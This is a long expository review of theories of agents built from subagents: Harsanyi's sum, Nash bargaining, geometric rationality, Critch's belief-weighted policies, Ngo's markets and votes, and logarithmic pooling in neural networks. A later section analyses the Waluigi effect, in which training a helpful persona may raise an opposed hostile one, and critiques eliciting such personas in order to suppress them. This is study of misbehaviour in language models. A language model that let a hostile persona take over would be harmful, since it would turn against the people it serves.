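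Ex-Ante Pareto rules out a merged agent with a taste for equality, such as one with a utility of x(1 − x) for each division. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between half the cake for certain and a coin flip for all of it, so the merged agent must be indifferent too. With this utility function, it would instead value the even split at 1/4 and the coin flip at 0.

The problem disappears when each person has diminishing returns. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their share, the equally weighted sum √x + √(1 − x) is highest at an even split. The problem returns when the coalition has to divide chances of getting something indivisible, because each person's expected utility is always proportional to their chance of getting it.

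In 1950 John Nash proposed that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, and Alice's share is x. If both would otherwise get nothing, the product is x(1 − x), which is 0 when either gets the whole cake and highest at x = 1/2. If Alice could get a fifth of the cake by walking away, the product becomes (x − 0.2)(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.6, so she gets her fifth plus half of the rest.

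Doubling Alice's utilities doubles the product for every division and so doesn't change which division is best. Nash's solution therefore doesn't require a common utility scale. But it depends on what would happen without an agreement, which is hard to specify for two subagents of one person, since neither can leave.

### Preferring a coin flip to either outcome

Scott Garrabrant, one of the authors of *Embedded Agency*, has extended Nash's product to choices between lotteries in general. In what he calls geometric rationality, a coalition works out each subagent's expected utility from a lottery L and then takes a weighted geometric mean:

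G(L) = E[U₁]^p₁ × E[U₂]^p₂ × … × E[Uₙ]^pₙ

The weights p sum to one, and no utility may be negative. With equal weights, this rule ranks lotteries in the same order as Nash's product. With unequal weights, it divides the cake in proportion to them, so a subagent with a weight of 0.7 gets 70% of the cake, whereas a weighted sum would give it the whole cake. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe a similar method for philanthropists who are unsure which moral theory is right, who can split donations among charities in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend each one. They report that something like this method already distributes billions of dollars.

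If Alice and Bob both want a hat, and Alice gets it with probability q, the product of their expected utilities is q(1 − q). Giving the hat to either of them for certain makes the product 0, while a fair coin flip makes it 1/4. No expected utility maximiser can rank the flip above both sure outcomes.

This preference breaks Independence. The coalition is indifferent between "Alice gets the hat" and "Bob gets the hat". Mixing each outcome 50–50 with "Alice gets the hat" leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into the fair coin flip. Independence requires the coalition to remain indifferent, but it prefers the flip. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces the example to a 1967 paper by the economist Peter Diamond, later adapted by Mark Machina, about a parent with one indivisible gift for two children. It also shows that even very weak requirements of fair chances conflict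 with Independence.

Garrabrant argues that the axiom should go. He describes a married couple choosing a city, and the following utilities fit his story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If California is not an option, the couple chooses Boston, because the product of their utilities is 8 there and 3 in Atlanta. But suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, and they will move there if he gets it. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, for a product of 18.04. With Boston as the fallback, their expected utilities are 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6. So they plan to move to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job, because he already has a good chance of getting what he wants.

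If the job falls through, a trader might offer to switch the couple to Boston for a small fee, knowing that they would prefer Boston if they started afresh. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse and stick to the plan. The couple have to keep track of the chances they have already given out. Otherwise, after a fair coin flip awarded the hat to Alice, they would have the same reason to flip again.

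Readers suggested ways to keep Independence. The couple could treat "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes, which would allow a single utility function but require listing more outcomes. Or Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they end up in Boston. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who could transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and settle up afterwards, but his example assumes that no efficient payment is available.

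The couple's choices also answer the objection that any good merger produces an expected utility maximiser, because no fixed weights fit both of their plans. Subagents have no reason to settle for a policy that isn't Pareto-optimal, and if they can randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities for some choice of weights. The couple's plan when California is possible does so if Alice's weight is above 0.75. With that weight, they would also choose Atlanta when California was never possible, but they actually choose Boston, which requires a weight below 0.75. An investigator could look for such a coalition by varying the chance of an option everyone would accept and checking whether the choice between the others changes.

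### Subagents with different beliefs

Members of Harsanyi's group may have different aims, but they must agree on probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, dropped this requirement. He considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them, and proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must, at every step, choose the action that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂]

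Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability player 1 assigned to those observations given the machine's actions, and E₁[U₁] is the utility player 1 would now expect from the action. The machine evaluates each player's utility using that player's own beliefs, and each player's effective weight changes in proportion to the probability that player assigned to the observations.

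Suppose the players start with weights of 0.5 each, and one assigned a probability of 0.8 to an event that then happens, while the other assigned it 0.4. Multiplying each player's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Dividing both by their total of 0.6 gives new weights of 2/3 and 1/3. After another observation with the same two probabilities, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here the better predictor gains influence over what the machine does.

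*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the theorem with a robot that has to divide a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing it. A robot with fixed weights can't match this, because it divides the cake the same way whatever the colour. It gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives Alice everything if it is above 2/3, and halves the cake in between.

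The policy is in effect a bet, which Alice and Bob both like only because each thinks the other is wrong. Someone who considered red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give them 15 each, and would advise them to share the cake instead. So a policy can be Pareto-optimal by the subagents' own beliefs even though a neutral observer thinks another policy would be better for all of them.

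To prove the theorem, Critch imagines that a weighted coin toss determined at the start whether player 1's beliefs and utilities are both correct or player 2's are. A policy is Pareto-optimal for the two players only if it is the best policy for a single agent in this imaginary situation. The agent's observations are then evidence about how the coin landed. Critch calls the coin a fiction, but suggests that a person who approximately followed such a policy might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question. The equivalence also means that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a coalition that settles bets between its members from one agent who treats facts about the world as evidence about what is valuable.

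If the players share the same beliefs, the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. Even a machine that serves player 1 and ignores player 2 can be Pareto-optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. It also assumes that each player knows the other's beliefs and doesn't want to revise their own in response. Critch lists several problems for later work, including what the players could get without an agreement and whether they would report their beliefs and utilities honestly. Critch and Russell add that the players must still be willing to honour the contract after one of them has lost the bet.

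### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo's account of coalitions begins with two problems, dishonesty and broken agreements. Subagents usually can't inspect one another's utilities and have to ask, so each has a reason to exaggerate. If they settle a dispute with a coin flip, the loser gains nothing by keeping the agreement.

One reader replied that Ngo's cake example is no problem for subagents with linear utilities, because they would accept a gamble. Suppose that on half of all days the resources can make ten cakes for Alice or eight for Bob, and on the other days eight for Alice or ten for Bob. Splitting the resources evenly gives each of them five cakes on half the days and four on the rest, for an average of 4.5. Giving all the resources to whoever would get ten cakes that day gives each of them an average of 5. Both should therefore prefer a merged agent that maximizes the total number of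 cakes, regardless of who gets them.

Ngo accepted the argument for ideal bargainers but thought it failed once conditions were slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob would have an incentive to misstate what it costs to serve them. If Alice found out that Bob would be cheaper to serve from now on, she would have reason to leave. An ally of Bob's could also divert Alice's resources to Bob by offering cheap cakes on the condition that Bob eats them.

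Ngo proposes that subagents in this position should agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, one in which each does best by being honest. His main example is the rule in which one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. If Alice cuts a plain cake unevenly, Bob takes the larger piece, so she does best to cut it in half. The rule works less well when tastes differ and the cutter knows it. For example, if half the cake is chocolate and Bob cares only about that half, while Alice likes both halves equally, she can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice keeps almost three quarters of the cake.

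Subagents could also put each member in charge of one kind of decision, take turns at random, or let one member choose which of the others decides. All these procedures have the advantage of applying to situations nobody foresaw. An agreement that Alice decides about food and Bob about travel covers a restaurant that neither has heard of, whereas a complete policy would have to include it in advance.

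Ngo reaches a similar design starting from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain tries to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensations, either by revising the predictions or by acting to make them true. A goal, on this view, is a prediction so rigid that it is easier to change the world than to give it up. Ngo defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of such beliefs and goals. The stricter the standard of consistency, the smaller and more numerous the subagents, which can range from someone's beliefs and desires about one object to a whole ideology.

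When such clusters disagree, the usual method is to average their predictions and give more weight to the more confident ones. But a subagent can then gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo suggests different remedies for beliefs, actions and values:

- For beliefs, subagents trade in a prediction market, where those who think an event is underpriced buy shares that pay out if it happens.
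- For actions, they bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan and collect the resulting reward, an idea taken from work on bounded rational inductive agents. A plan often needs control of many actions at once, so one bidder has to win all of them.
- For values, they vote, because no later observation can show whose values were right.

He hypothesises that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would in many cases settle on something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. Market prices could then serve as the composite agent's beliefs, and the results of votes as its goals.

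Ngo cites Critch's theorem in support because, under it, subagents bet their influence on their predictions. The support is limited because Critch assumes that everyone's beliefs and utilities are already known, whereas markets and auctions are used because they aren't. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

*Coalitional agency* (2024), an earlier version of the account, discusses what would make agreements between subagents binding when nobody outside can enforce them. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past selves' promises has no reason to expect its future selves to keep its own. It is still unclear whether this is enough to hold a coalition together. *Coalitional agency* also raises the worry that letting many subagents contribute to every decision may gradually make the agent dysfunctional, as it does some organisations.

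### Voting on values

Ngo takes his voting rule from Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They imagine that a person unsure which moral theory is right has a parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour a rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

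Random-ballot voting gives a majority a reason to compromise. Suppose 60 delegates want one policy and 40 want another, and each side values its own policy at 1 and the other's at 0. Both sides value a third policy at 0.8. Under majority rule, the 60 can get 1 by refusing to bargain. Under random-ballot voting, refusing gives them an expected 0.6 and the 40 an expected 0.4, so both sides do better by voting for the third policy.

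In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours pork pie, 30% in one that counts vertebrates and favours linguine with clams, 10% in one that counts all animals and favours lentil curry, and 20% in one that forbids eating pork. She would choose the pie if she followed the theory she finds most plausible, and the linguine if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it and the delegates who care only about Kira's welfare have little at stake.

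Without bargaining, a delegate has no reason to misreport its favourite option, because its ballot matters only if it is the one drawn. Bargaining weakens this advantage, since delegates can start from extreme positions to win larger concessions. The draw can also select an option that almost no delegates support. Newberry and Ord would avoid this by having the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. They can stipulate this deception in a thought experiment, but real subagents that learned from experience would eventually notice it.

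Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 concerns voting rules that turn any set of voters' rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive group ranking. Arrow required that the group rank A above B whenever every voter does, and that the group's ranking of A and B depend only on how the voters rank those two. He proved that the only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular voter's strict preferences.

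Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use more than rankings, such as Harsanyi's sum and Nash's product, which both use how strongly each member prefers one option to another. It also doesn't apply to a vote between only two options. Random-ballot voting is not covered either, because it produces a lottery instead of a group ranking, and no voter is certain to get their way. But an agent that drew a new ballot for every decision could choose A over B today and B over A tomorrow.

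Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament that decides by majority can have cyclic preferences. If it decides issues one at a time, it may also make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have chosen. Combining all the decisions into one bargain would solve this, because delegates could concede on matters they care little about in exchange for getting their way on those they care about most, but nobody could work out such a bargain in practice.

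### Whether an agent has to be a coalition

A reader of Ngo's proposal objected that an ordinary agent, without built-in subagents, could listen to others by working out what a coalition would decide and choosing to do that. Ngo replied that economics could likewise do without companies, since individuals could sign separate contracts with one another. But a firm is often easier to understand through the policy that governs all its staff and the struggles over who sets that policy. The reader answered that this is no reason to define every individual as a company. Ngo's comparison shows that it can be useful to describe agents as coalitions, but not that all agents are coalitions.

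Critics also point to agents that seem to need no subagents. AIXI is an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but a simplified version, which keeps its beliefs separate from a single reward signal, has learned to play a variety of games. A basic chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula has no competing goals either. These examples refute the claim that every agent is made of subagents, but agents that face a wide range of problems may still tend to be.

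Ngo replies that AIXI and coalitions become alike in the limit of perfect planning, but that coalitions better model any agent that falls short of it. A strong chess program can ignore a player's intuition about a move because it has calculated the consequences. An agent planning a career can't calculate them that well, so it may need one part that understands the plan and another that can't identify a specific flaw but has learned that similar plans tend to fail. Forcing both parts to use the same concepts might lose what the second part has learned.

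The critic who brought up AIXI thought that an agent could keep several incompatible models without having them compete for control, and that further optimisation would turn most subagents into specialised components. His example is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that each do one job. The colony is so well coordinated that people mistake it for a single jellyfish, and treating it as one agent predicts its behaviour well. Coalitions may therefore become harder to detect from outside as they work together better.

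### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit has proposed requirements for a theory of such arrangements. The whole and its parts should be the same kind of mathematical object, so that the theory still applies when the parts have parts of their own. Both should have something like beliefs and goals. The theory should also be able to describe conflict between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this standard because a contract isn't an agent.

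Harsanyi's theorem meets the first requirement, since utility maximisers combine into another utility maximiser. But the summed utility cannot represent a part that resists the whole. Ngo's procedures keep the parts separate, and he proposes treating prices as beliefs and votes as goals in an attempt to make the whole an agent too. He has no theorem showing that prices and votes produced this way would fit together as one agent's beliefs and goals.

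Kulveit compares the subject to the study of strategy before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of it but had no common mathematics. He hopes that a mathematical theory of the subject could describe how an AI system trained to be both helpful and harmless might reconcile the two aims as it develops, and could define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He observes that some people suppress many of their own motives, while others look for arrangements that all their motives can accept.

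A reader doubted that minds have agent-like parts. He argued that dividing a mind into agents is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that the components of AI systems will have different abilities and tendencies without being much like agents. Kulveit expects the first human-level AI systems to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the reader also doubts that human minds are made up of agents.

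Ngo doesn't require agency at every level. His lowest-level subagents can have very narrow aims, such as one that assigns 1 to picking up a cup within the next second, 0 to failing and −10 to knocking it over. Over such a short period, planning is hard to distinguish from habit. Agency also may not increase steadily from one level to the next. Garrabrant has pointed out that a kidney looks less like an independent agent than a single cell does, although a kidney is made of cells and is itself part of a body.

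## Subagents as probability distributions that are pooled

The smallest subagents in Ngo's account have something closer to habits than plans, and a habit makes some outcomes more likely than others. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) builds a theory of composite agents from such tendencies. It describes each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes that represents both what the subagent expects and what it wants. For instance, a subagent that likes cats assigns a high probability to stroking one. This follows active inference, in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true.

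Language models fit this description in one respect, which is that a model's distribution over outcomes is also its policy. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and then draws one.

### Linear and logarithmic pools

Suppose n subagents have distributions P₁ to Pₙ and weights β₁ to βₙ that sum to one. A linear pool averages their probabilities for each outcome o:

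P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, after raising each to the power of its weight:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all outcomes, makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. Lee and colleagues take the weights as given, whereas Ngo's coalitional agency concerns the procedures subagents might use to settle them.

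Linear and logarithmic pools treat strong objections differently. If one of two equally weighted subagents gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0, the outcome's probability is 0.25 in the linear pool and 0 in the logarithmic pool. Any subagent with a positive weight can therefore veto an outcome in a logarithmic pool by giving it a probability of 0. A linear pool works like random-ballot voting, with each subagent's weight as its share of the ballots.

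Each pool also minimises a weighted average of Kullback–Leibler divergences between the pooled distribution P and the members' distributions Pᵢ, but in opposite directions. The divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, and it is large when outcomes that are common under P are very unlikely under Q. The logarithmic pool is the P that minimises the weighted average of KL(P‖Pᵢ), so it gives little probability to outcomes that are almost impossible under any member's distribution. The linear pool minimises the weighted average of KL(Pᵢ‖P), so it avoids ruling out outcomes that are likely under some member's distribution.

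Lee and colleagues base their theory on the logarithmic pool, partly because neural networks already do the multiplication it requires. The last layer of a language model gives every token a score, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If two parts of the network add a and b to a token's logit, they multiply its probability before the division by eᵃ and eᵇ. We can therefore write any sum of contributions to the logits as a logarithmic pool.

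As with Harsanyi's sum, the result doesn't determine the weights. A subagent with a weight of 1/2 that considers one token 4 times as likely as another has the same effect as one with a weight of 1/4 that considers it 16 times as likely.

Softmax also connects the pool to Harsanyi's theorem. If subagent i's utility for an outcome is log Pᵢ(o), the weighted sum of the subagents' utilities is a utility function for the composite, and applying softmax to it gives the logarithmic pool. But Harsanyi's group would always choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum, while this composite only chooses it more often than any other outcome.

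### When every member gains

Lee and colleagues measure what a subagent gets out of joining a composite by its welfare gap:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

The first term is the subagent's expected utility when outcomes come from the pool, and the second is its expected utility when they come from its own distribution. A positive gap means the subagent does better in the composite. The logarithms are natural, so the gap is measured in nats.

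The gap also equals H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ), where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. A subagent gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than its own by more than the divergence between them.

With two outcomes, two subagents with different distributions can't both gain, or even have one gain while the other breaks even. Let xᵢ be the probability that subagent i gives to staying in rather than going out, and let x be the pool's. The gap then simplifies to

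Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

Suppose one subagent assigns probability 2/3 (odds of 2 to 1) to staying in, and the other assigns 8/9 (8 to 1). With equal weights, the pool's odds are √(2 × 8) = 4 to 1, so its probability of staying in is x = 0.8. The first subagent gains 0.09 nats because its preferred outcome becomes more likely, but the second loses 0.18. In general, the pool's log odds are a weighted average of the members' log odds, so the pool is always less extreme than the most confident member, and that member loses. If two subagents favour different outcomes, both lose.

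Linear pooling can't benefit every member either, however many outcomes there are. The entropy of a mixture of different distributions, H(P), exceeds the weighted average of their entropies, H(Pᵢ). The divergences reduce the gaps further, so the weighted average of the gaps is negative and at least one member must lose.

Under logarithmic pooling, a third outcome makes it possible for everyone to gain. Suppose two equally weighted subagents both like staying in, but the first also likes the cinema and the second also likes football:

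| | Stay in | Cinema | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 0.6 | 0.3999 | 0.0001 |
| Second subagent | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.3999 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9794 | 0.0103 | 0.0103 |
| Linear pool | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the logarithmic pool, the product for staying in is 0.6, and for each outing it is √(0.3999 × 0.0001) = 0.0063. Dividing by their total of 0.6126 gives the probabilities in the table. On its own, the first subagent has an expected utility of

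0.6 × (−0.511) + 0.3999 × (−0.917) + 0.0001 × (−9.210) = −0.674

In the pool, it has

0.9794 × (−0.511) + 0.0103 × (−0.917) + 0.0103 × (−9.210) = −0.605

It gains 0.07 nats, and by symmetry so does the second subagent. Under the linear pool, each would lose 1.66.

The first subagent gains because staying in, which it slightly prefers to the cinema, largely replaces the cinema. This benefit outweighs the harm from the probability of football rising from 0.01% to about 1%. If we change the two smaller probabilities to 0.399 and 0.001, the pool becomes 0.938, 0.031 and 0.031. Football is now likely enough to outweigh the benefit, and each subagent loses 0.04 nats. So these subagents both gain only if each intensely dislikes the other's outing.

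Lee and colleagues prove that a group in which everyone gains exists for any number of subagents and any weights, as long as no member has all the weight. Their construction gives each subagent a private outcome that the others almost rule out, and a shared outcome that everyone considers likely. But some subagents can't form such a group under any weights. If three subagents each put 0.98 on a different outcome and 0.01 on each of the other two, the pool will give at least one subagent's favourite outcome a probability of no more than a third, and that subagent will lose more than 2.9 nats.

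The result also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Both subagents in the table stay in with probability 0.6, but their logarithmic pool stays in with probability 0.98. If we count the cinema and football as a single outcome, "going out", both subagents have the distribution (0.6, 0.4), so their pool does too, and neither subagent gains. Anyone testing whether subagents benefit from their composite must therefore first justify the list of outcomes.

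### Whether a prediction is a preference

These results depend heavily on defining welfare as log probability. Lee and colleagues first define the pool for subagents whose welfare is separate from their probabilities, and in that case everyone can gain even with two outcomes. Suppose one subagent stays in on nine evenings out of ten but would rather go out, and the other goes out equally often but would rather stay in. Their equally weighted pool does each half the time, so both get what they want more often.

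They justify using log probability by pointing out that developers commonly train neural networks to raise the log probability they give to the correct answer or the actual next token. But this training rewards a network for matching data that it doesn't control, whereas the welfare gap holds a subagent's distribution fixed and compares how well different outcomes suit it. A language model may predict a spelling mistake because the writer has already made several, and predicting it correctly isn't evidence that any part of the model wants mistakes.

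The comparison with acting alone also assumes that a subagent draws outcomes at random from its own distribution. If the first subagent in the table could choose, it would stay in every evening and get a utility of −0.511, which is better than the −0.605 it gets from the pool. No pool can give a subagent more than the utility of its favourite outcome, so an expected utility maximiser that could choose its outcome alone would gain nothing from pooling. The gains exist only for subagents that don't maximise their own utility when left alone, which may be true of a habit or a language model that samples its words.

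### Any distribution can be split

The theory also covers splitting a composite into possible subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents, none of them identical to the whole. This holds for any weights chosen in advance, as long as at least two are positive.

We can split a distribution P into two equally weighted subagents by choosing almost any distribution Q as the second and making the first proportional to P²/Q. Suppose someone works on half of her evenings, sleeps on a quarter and watches television on a quarter. If the second subagent prefers sleep, with probabilities of 1/4 for work, 1/2 for sleep and 1/4 for television, the first has 8/11, 1/11 and 2/11, in the same order. If the second prefers television, with 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the first has 8/11,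 2/11 and 1/11. Pooling either pair reproduces her behaviour exactly.

A second theorem shows that an investigator can specify several subagents, such as drives for food and company, and still find others that produce the agent's output when pooled with them. The output therefore can't rule out a wrong guess about one subagent, and even a correct guess doesn't determine the rest.

Requiring that every subagent gain rules out some decompositions, but it doesn't single out one as real. Exact copies of the composite all break even, and Lee and colleagues show that near copies generally can't all gain. But if two subagents both gain, they still do after a small change to one that is offset by a change to the other. There is also no reason why the parts of a real agent must all benefit from belonging to it. For example, the logarithmic pool in the table is also the pool of a subagent that considers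 all three outcomes equally likely and another that stays in 99.98% of the time. The first breaks even and the second loses 0.19 nats, although the composite behaves exactly as before.

### A gain for the parent and a loss for the child

Jan Kulveit wanted a theory of agents made of agents to work at every level. Logarithmic pooling does this in one sense, because the composite doesn't change if we replace a subagent with parts that pool to the same distribution and divide its weight among them. But the welfare of the parts may differ from that of the subagent they replace.

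Take the first subagent from the table, which gains 0.07 nats from the composite, and split it into two children with equal weights:

| | Stay in | Cinema | Football | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.6 | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | +0.07 |
| Film lover | 0.1304 | 0.8693 | 0.0002 | −1.69 |
| Homebody | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.00002 | +0.03 |

Pooling the children's distributions gives the parent's distribution, so the composite still stays in 98% of the time. The homebody likes this, but the film lover hardly ever gets to the cinema. Lee and colleagues prove that any group in which everyone gains has a split that leaves some child worse off. They can make that child's loss as large as they like by making its distribution extreme enough. But if a parent gains, children that closely resemble it also gain.

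This lets the theory represent conflict between levels, as when a person benefits from a job that frustrates one of her desires. It also means that whether a composite benefits all its members depends on how finely the investigator divides them.

### Strengthening one persona and raising its opposite

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. This is the claim that after developers train a language model to have a desirable property, users can more easily make it show the opposite property. The essay *thoughts on the waluigi effect* explains this in terms of bits. The model assigns a probability to each character it could play, and specifying a character with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. According to the essay, specifying the opposed character takes far fewer bits once the wanted one is present. For example,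 describing an anti-croissant revolutionary takes many details, but making him a secret croissant loyalist takes only a few more.

According to the essay, this reasoning shouldn't apply to simple traits. A model that has learned the words "kind" and "unkind" can already act out either, so asking for kindness doesn't necessarily make unkindness easier to elicit. Many traits also lack a single opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist preacher, an atheist or a scientist.

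Lee and colleagues offer a different mechanism. They treat the model as a logarithmic pool of fixed personas, and training as a change in their weights. For each persona, they define a profile vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − E_P[log Pᵢ], which measures how much more the persona favours an outcome than it does on average. If each weight changes by a small amount Δβᵢ, the new distribution P′ satisfies

log(P′(o)/P(o)) ≈ Δβ₁v₁(o) + … + Δβₙvₙ(o)

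A persona counts as opposed to Luigi if its profile is negatively correlated with his, averaged over the model's current behaviour. This definition doesn't require one exact opposite, but it also includes personas that aren't hostile. If Luigi writes long answers, a curt and honest persona might count as opposed to him.

Suppose Luigi's weight rises by δ while training keeps the root-mean-square change in log probabilities below ε. If ε is smaller than δ times the size of Luigi's profile, personas opposed to Luigi must gain weight, or personas aligned with Luigi must lose it, to offset Luigi's influence.

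An example with only two outcomes, a helpful reply and a hostile one, shows how this works. Luigi is helpful with a probability of 0.8, Waluigi with 0.2 and a neutral persona with 0.5:

| Change in weights | Luigi | Waluigi | Neutral | Chance of a helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Luigi takes weight from neutral | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 53.5% |
| Luigi takes weight from Waluigi | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 56.9% |
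| Luigi and Waluigi both take weight from neutral | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50% |

If the model must remain exactly as helpful as before, Luigi's weight can rise from 0.2 to 0.3 only if Waluigi's weight rises too. The extra 0.1 can come entirely from the neutral persona if training allows the log probabilities to change by slightly more than 0.07, or entirely from Waluigi if it allows about twice that change.

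Lee and colleagues consider the case where only one persona opposes Luigi and none of the others loses weight, and conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise. But this case can't occur, because the weights sum to one. If Luigi gains weight and no persona except Waluigi can lose any, Waluigi's weight would also have to fall. For both to gain, a neutral or friendly persona must lose weight, as in the last row of the table.

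The theorem also doesn't explain why training would strengthen Luigi while preventing most of the resulting change in behaviour. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier version, to preserve its abilities. But they train for helpfulness because they want the model to become more helpful, and if training prevents that change, Luigi doesn't need more weight. The approximation also becomes less reliable as the weights change more, and turning a model that continues text into an assistant may change its behaviour a lot.

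The assumption of fixed personas is harder to defend. Lee and colleagues motivate the limit on change with another theorem: if a composite has a decomposition in which every persona gains, so does every composite close enough to it. The proof keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the personas. By the same construction, training could make the model slightly more helpful, with every persona still gaining, without raising Waluigi's weight. In real models, *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training changed the effects of different persona attributes by different amounts but generally kept their direction, which is compatible with changing weights on fairly stable personas.

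### Eliciting Waluigi in order to suppress him

Lee and colleagues also argue that developers can reduce harmful behaviour more by eliciting Waluigi and then suppressing him than by only strengthening Luigi. They ask how far the probability of a set of harmful outcomes can fall if the model's log probabilities change by at most ε. Each persona's profile gives a direction in which developers can push the model. The largest possible reduction is approximately ε times a number that measures how well combinations of these directions separate harmful outcomes from harmless ones.

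Eliciting Waluigi adds a direction, and this number rises if the new direction helps with the separation in a way the old ones could not. The contributions combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so if the number is 0.06 without Waluigi and the new direction contributes 0.08 at right angles, it becomes √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. With ε = 0.1, developers could then reduce a 5% rate of harmful behaviour to about 4.0%, compared with 4.4% without the new direction.

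The theorem compares the best possible result with and without the extra direction, but the comparison doesn't include any downside of obtaining that direction. In practice, eliciting a hostile persona would temporarily raise the rate of harmful behaviour and might use up some of the permitted change. The algebra also holds whether or not the model misbehaves, so any other method of finding the same direction would work equally well. Ordinary training can change a network in many ways besides reweighting its existing personas, so the useful direction may be available from the start. The result is a reason to look for directions associated with harmful behaviour, but it doesn't establish that developers should first train a model to behave badly.

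### Pools in actual networks

Lee and colleagues describe the Waluigi analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't identify Luigi, Waluigi or any other persona in an actual model. They call the personas "heuristic names for directions or components" of the probability model. Their theorems don't require these components to make sense to a person or to match a particular circuit in the network. If training does produce separate personas whose contributions to the logits add together, the formulas describe how they combine.

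Two of the theory's originators have since measured the welfare gap in trained networks. In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor divided the components of three language models into groups and counted a division as feasible if no group had a negative gap. Random divisions were often feasible in Llama 3.1 8B, rarely in Pythia 1.4B and never in Gemma 2 2B. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates so far, found a feasible division in all but one of the conditions they tried on trained models.

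When Ren and colleagues scrambled the models' parameters, feasible divisions became much harder to find, both at random and by searching. The gap therefore depends on something the networks learned during training. The researchers leave open whether that is a structure of subagents or a more general coherence among the components' contributions.

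## Internal markets in theory: traders and bidders

In an internal market, a subagent's influence depends on its wealth, which grows when its bets or plans succeed and shrinks when they fail. Harsanyi's theorem and logarithmic pooling, by contrast, do not determine how much weight each subagent gets. Ngo's account of coalitions draws on two market theories: logical induction, in which a betting market produces an agent's beliefs, and bounded rational inductive agents, in which repeated auctions choose its actions.

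### Bidding for control

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. The economist William Vickrey compared the two in 1961.

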